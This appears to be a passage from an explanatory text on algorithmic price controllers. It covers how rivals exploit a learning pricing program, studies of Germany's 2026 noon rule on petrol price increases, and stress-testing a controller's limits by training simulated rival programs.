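Prices can rise even if the rival does not know about the threat. In an extension of the model, the rival's program has data only on its own prices and profits, and it learns by making small price changes and keeping those that raise its profit. If the fast seller follows 75% of every change, a $1 cut by the learning program gains only a quarter of the sales it would have gained had the fast seller kept its price fixed. The program therefore sets prices as if customers cared little about price, and its own price gradually rises. If both sellers set prices simultaneously, the same learning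 method would lead to competitive prices.

A counterpart can thus exploit a learning controller. An owner can reduce this risk by recording rivals' prices during each trial change, so that the program can separate customers' reactions from the rival's. These results are theoretical, but the paper cites some related evidence from petrol stations. Byrne and colleagues studied a retailer that could no longer react quickly to rivals' prices after a legal settlement, and found that unequal pricing speeds raised prices.

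A marketplace owner may have little incentive to stop this. Brown and MacKay show that a platform that puts its sellers' profits first gains by giving some sellers faster pricing tools than others. A platform that sells its own products gains by keeping the fastest tools for itself.

### Germany's noon rule for petrol prices

Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time, so the rule acts as a cooldown on increases only. The government introduced it after fuel prices rose sharply during the Iran War, to make prices clearer and reduce short spikes.

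Before the rule, stations changed their prices more than 20 times a day, in seven or eight cycles of sharp rises and gradual cuts. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rule reduced this to one cycle a day. According to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, the government's first evaluation found that stations changed prices six to seven times a day under the rule, and that prices were steadier but probably not lower.

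A simulation based on old records would have predicted cheaper fuel because it would not have accounted for station owners' ability to raise the noon price in response. Blocking every increase after noon in the March records could only have lowered the simulated prices or left them unchanged.

Jung and colleagues compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. They define the margin as the price without taxes and fees, minus the wholesale cost. Margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. They were lower in the morning and higher from noon to midnight. The increase was about a cent smaller at major-brand stations.

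*Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* separately estimates that petrol prices rose by nearly 5 cents, but it adds limited support because it studies the same event. The rule applied to every station at once, so Jung and colleagues had no unaffected German stations for comparison, and the war had unsettled wholesale markets. The increase was largest right after the change and then shrank, so it may not last.

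Neither study found a clear effect on diesel. Jung and colleagues estimated an increase of 2 to 3 cents, with a margin of error of about 5 cents either way, so an effect as large as the one on petrol is still possible.

Denter (2026), in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*, models why a station might start high. A station sets a price in the first part of the day and may only keep or lower it in the second. Suppose its most profitable price is €1.80 when demand is low and €2.10 when demand is high, and high demand later in the day has a probability of one half. If demand is low at first, the station's best opening price is

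(1.80 + 0.5 × 2.10)/(1 + 0.5) = €1.90

The station gives up some profit at the start so that it can charge €1.90 instead of €1.80 if demand rises. The expected average price is €1.875, the same as without the rule. Customers are better off on average because they pay less when demand is high and they want to buy more.

In Denter's model, the rule raises average prices only if high demand is both likely and much stronger than low demand. The station then opens at the high price even though nobody buys at that price while demand is low. Real petrol stations do not give up all their sales in quiet hours, so this part of the model explains the German increase poorly. The model also leaves out competition. In written evidence to the German parliament, Haucap, one of Jung's co-authors, expected stations to have less reason to cut prices in the afternoon, since a cut would reduce their margin through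 the night. He suggested moving the permitted increase to the evening.

Austria has had a similar rule since 2011, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. Denter lists a laboratory experiment in which the rule tended to raise prices and a study of actual Austrian prices that found reductions, especially for petrol. Austria publishes only the prices of the cheaper half of stations, which gives owners a reason to compete for a place on the list. The German rule has no such feature, so the Austrian results were an uncertain guide to what German stations would do.

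### Training a counterpart to exploit the rule

An owner can search for these weaknesses in simulation by training a program to profit from the controller's limits. Similarly, *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* sets out a way to simulate a new economic policy while letting people's expectations adjust to it, and applies it to two models of the American economy. Training lets a simulated rival adapt to the controller when its best response is too complicated to calculate.

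The trained counterpart should have the same goal as a real competitor, usually profit, and have access to the controller's settings. A skilled competitor would earn something against any controller, so the owner needs a baseline. The owner can train one counterpart against the controller with the limit and another against the same controller without it. The difference between their profits shows how much a rival gains from the limit.

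The owner should record the system's stability in the same runs, including the size of any swings, how long they last and whether anything reaches an output bound. Measuring only the counterpart's profit can miss serious harm, because it may earn little each time it triggers a shutdown that costs everyone else a great deal.

After measuring both, the owner changes the settings and trains the counterpart again. For example, the program can randomly draw a new edge for the dead band from the start of this section each time the rival sets a new price, instead of keeping the edge fixed at 3%. Suppose the rival gains in proportion to its undercut if the program ignores it, and gains nothing if the program responds. Its average gain is then proportional to the undercut times the chance that the program ignores it.

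| Edge of the dead band | Rival's best undercut | Rival's average gain | Chance of reacting to a harmless 1% fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3% | Just under 3% | 3.0 points | 0% |
| Random, 2% to 4% | 2% | 2.0 points | 0% |
| Random, 1% to 5% | 2.5% | 1.6 points | 0% |
| Random, 0% to 6% | 3% | 1.5 points | 17% |

Widening the range to 1–5% nearly halves the rival's gain. Widening it further saves almost nothing and makes the program react to noise, so the owner would keep it at 1–5%.

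The table also shows why the counterpart has to retrain after every change. A counterpart that had learned to undercut by 2.9% would gain only 1.6 points when the edge varied between 2% and 4%. The best undercut against that setting gains 2.0 points, so a test without retraining would understate the weakness by a fifth.

A counterpart that learns through small changes may miss some tricks. In the advertising example, raising the bid slightly above $8 gains nothing while the program is still bidding, and the profit appears only after a jump past $10. The owner should therefore start some training runs from known tricks, such as sending nine copies of a message or moving just after a cooldown begins. The owner should also train several counterparts together, because rivals that each gain a little from a trick may overload the system when they all use it.

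Retuning may go on indefinitely, since closing one gap can open another. It is reasonable to stop when several newly trained counterparts can gain only a little and the system stays stable against all of them. A real rival may still find a gap they missed, so the controller needs an output bound that does not depend on how rivals behave.

Once the controller is in use, the owner can watch for actions that cluster just inside a limit. If a rival's moves during ten-minute cooldowns were randomly timed, about 5 out of 50 would fall in the first minute. A count of 20 would suggest that the rival had learned the timing, or that its program responds immediately to each of the controller's moves. Comparing the count with records from before the cooldown was introduced helps distinguish the two. If the pattern is new, the owner can add it to the starting points for the next round of training.
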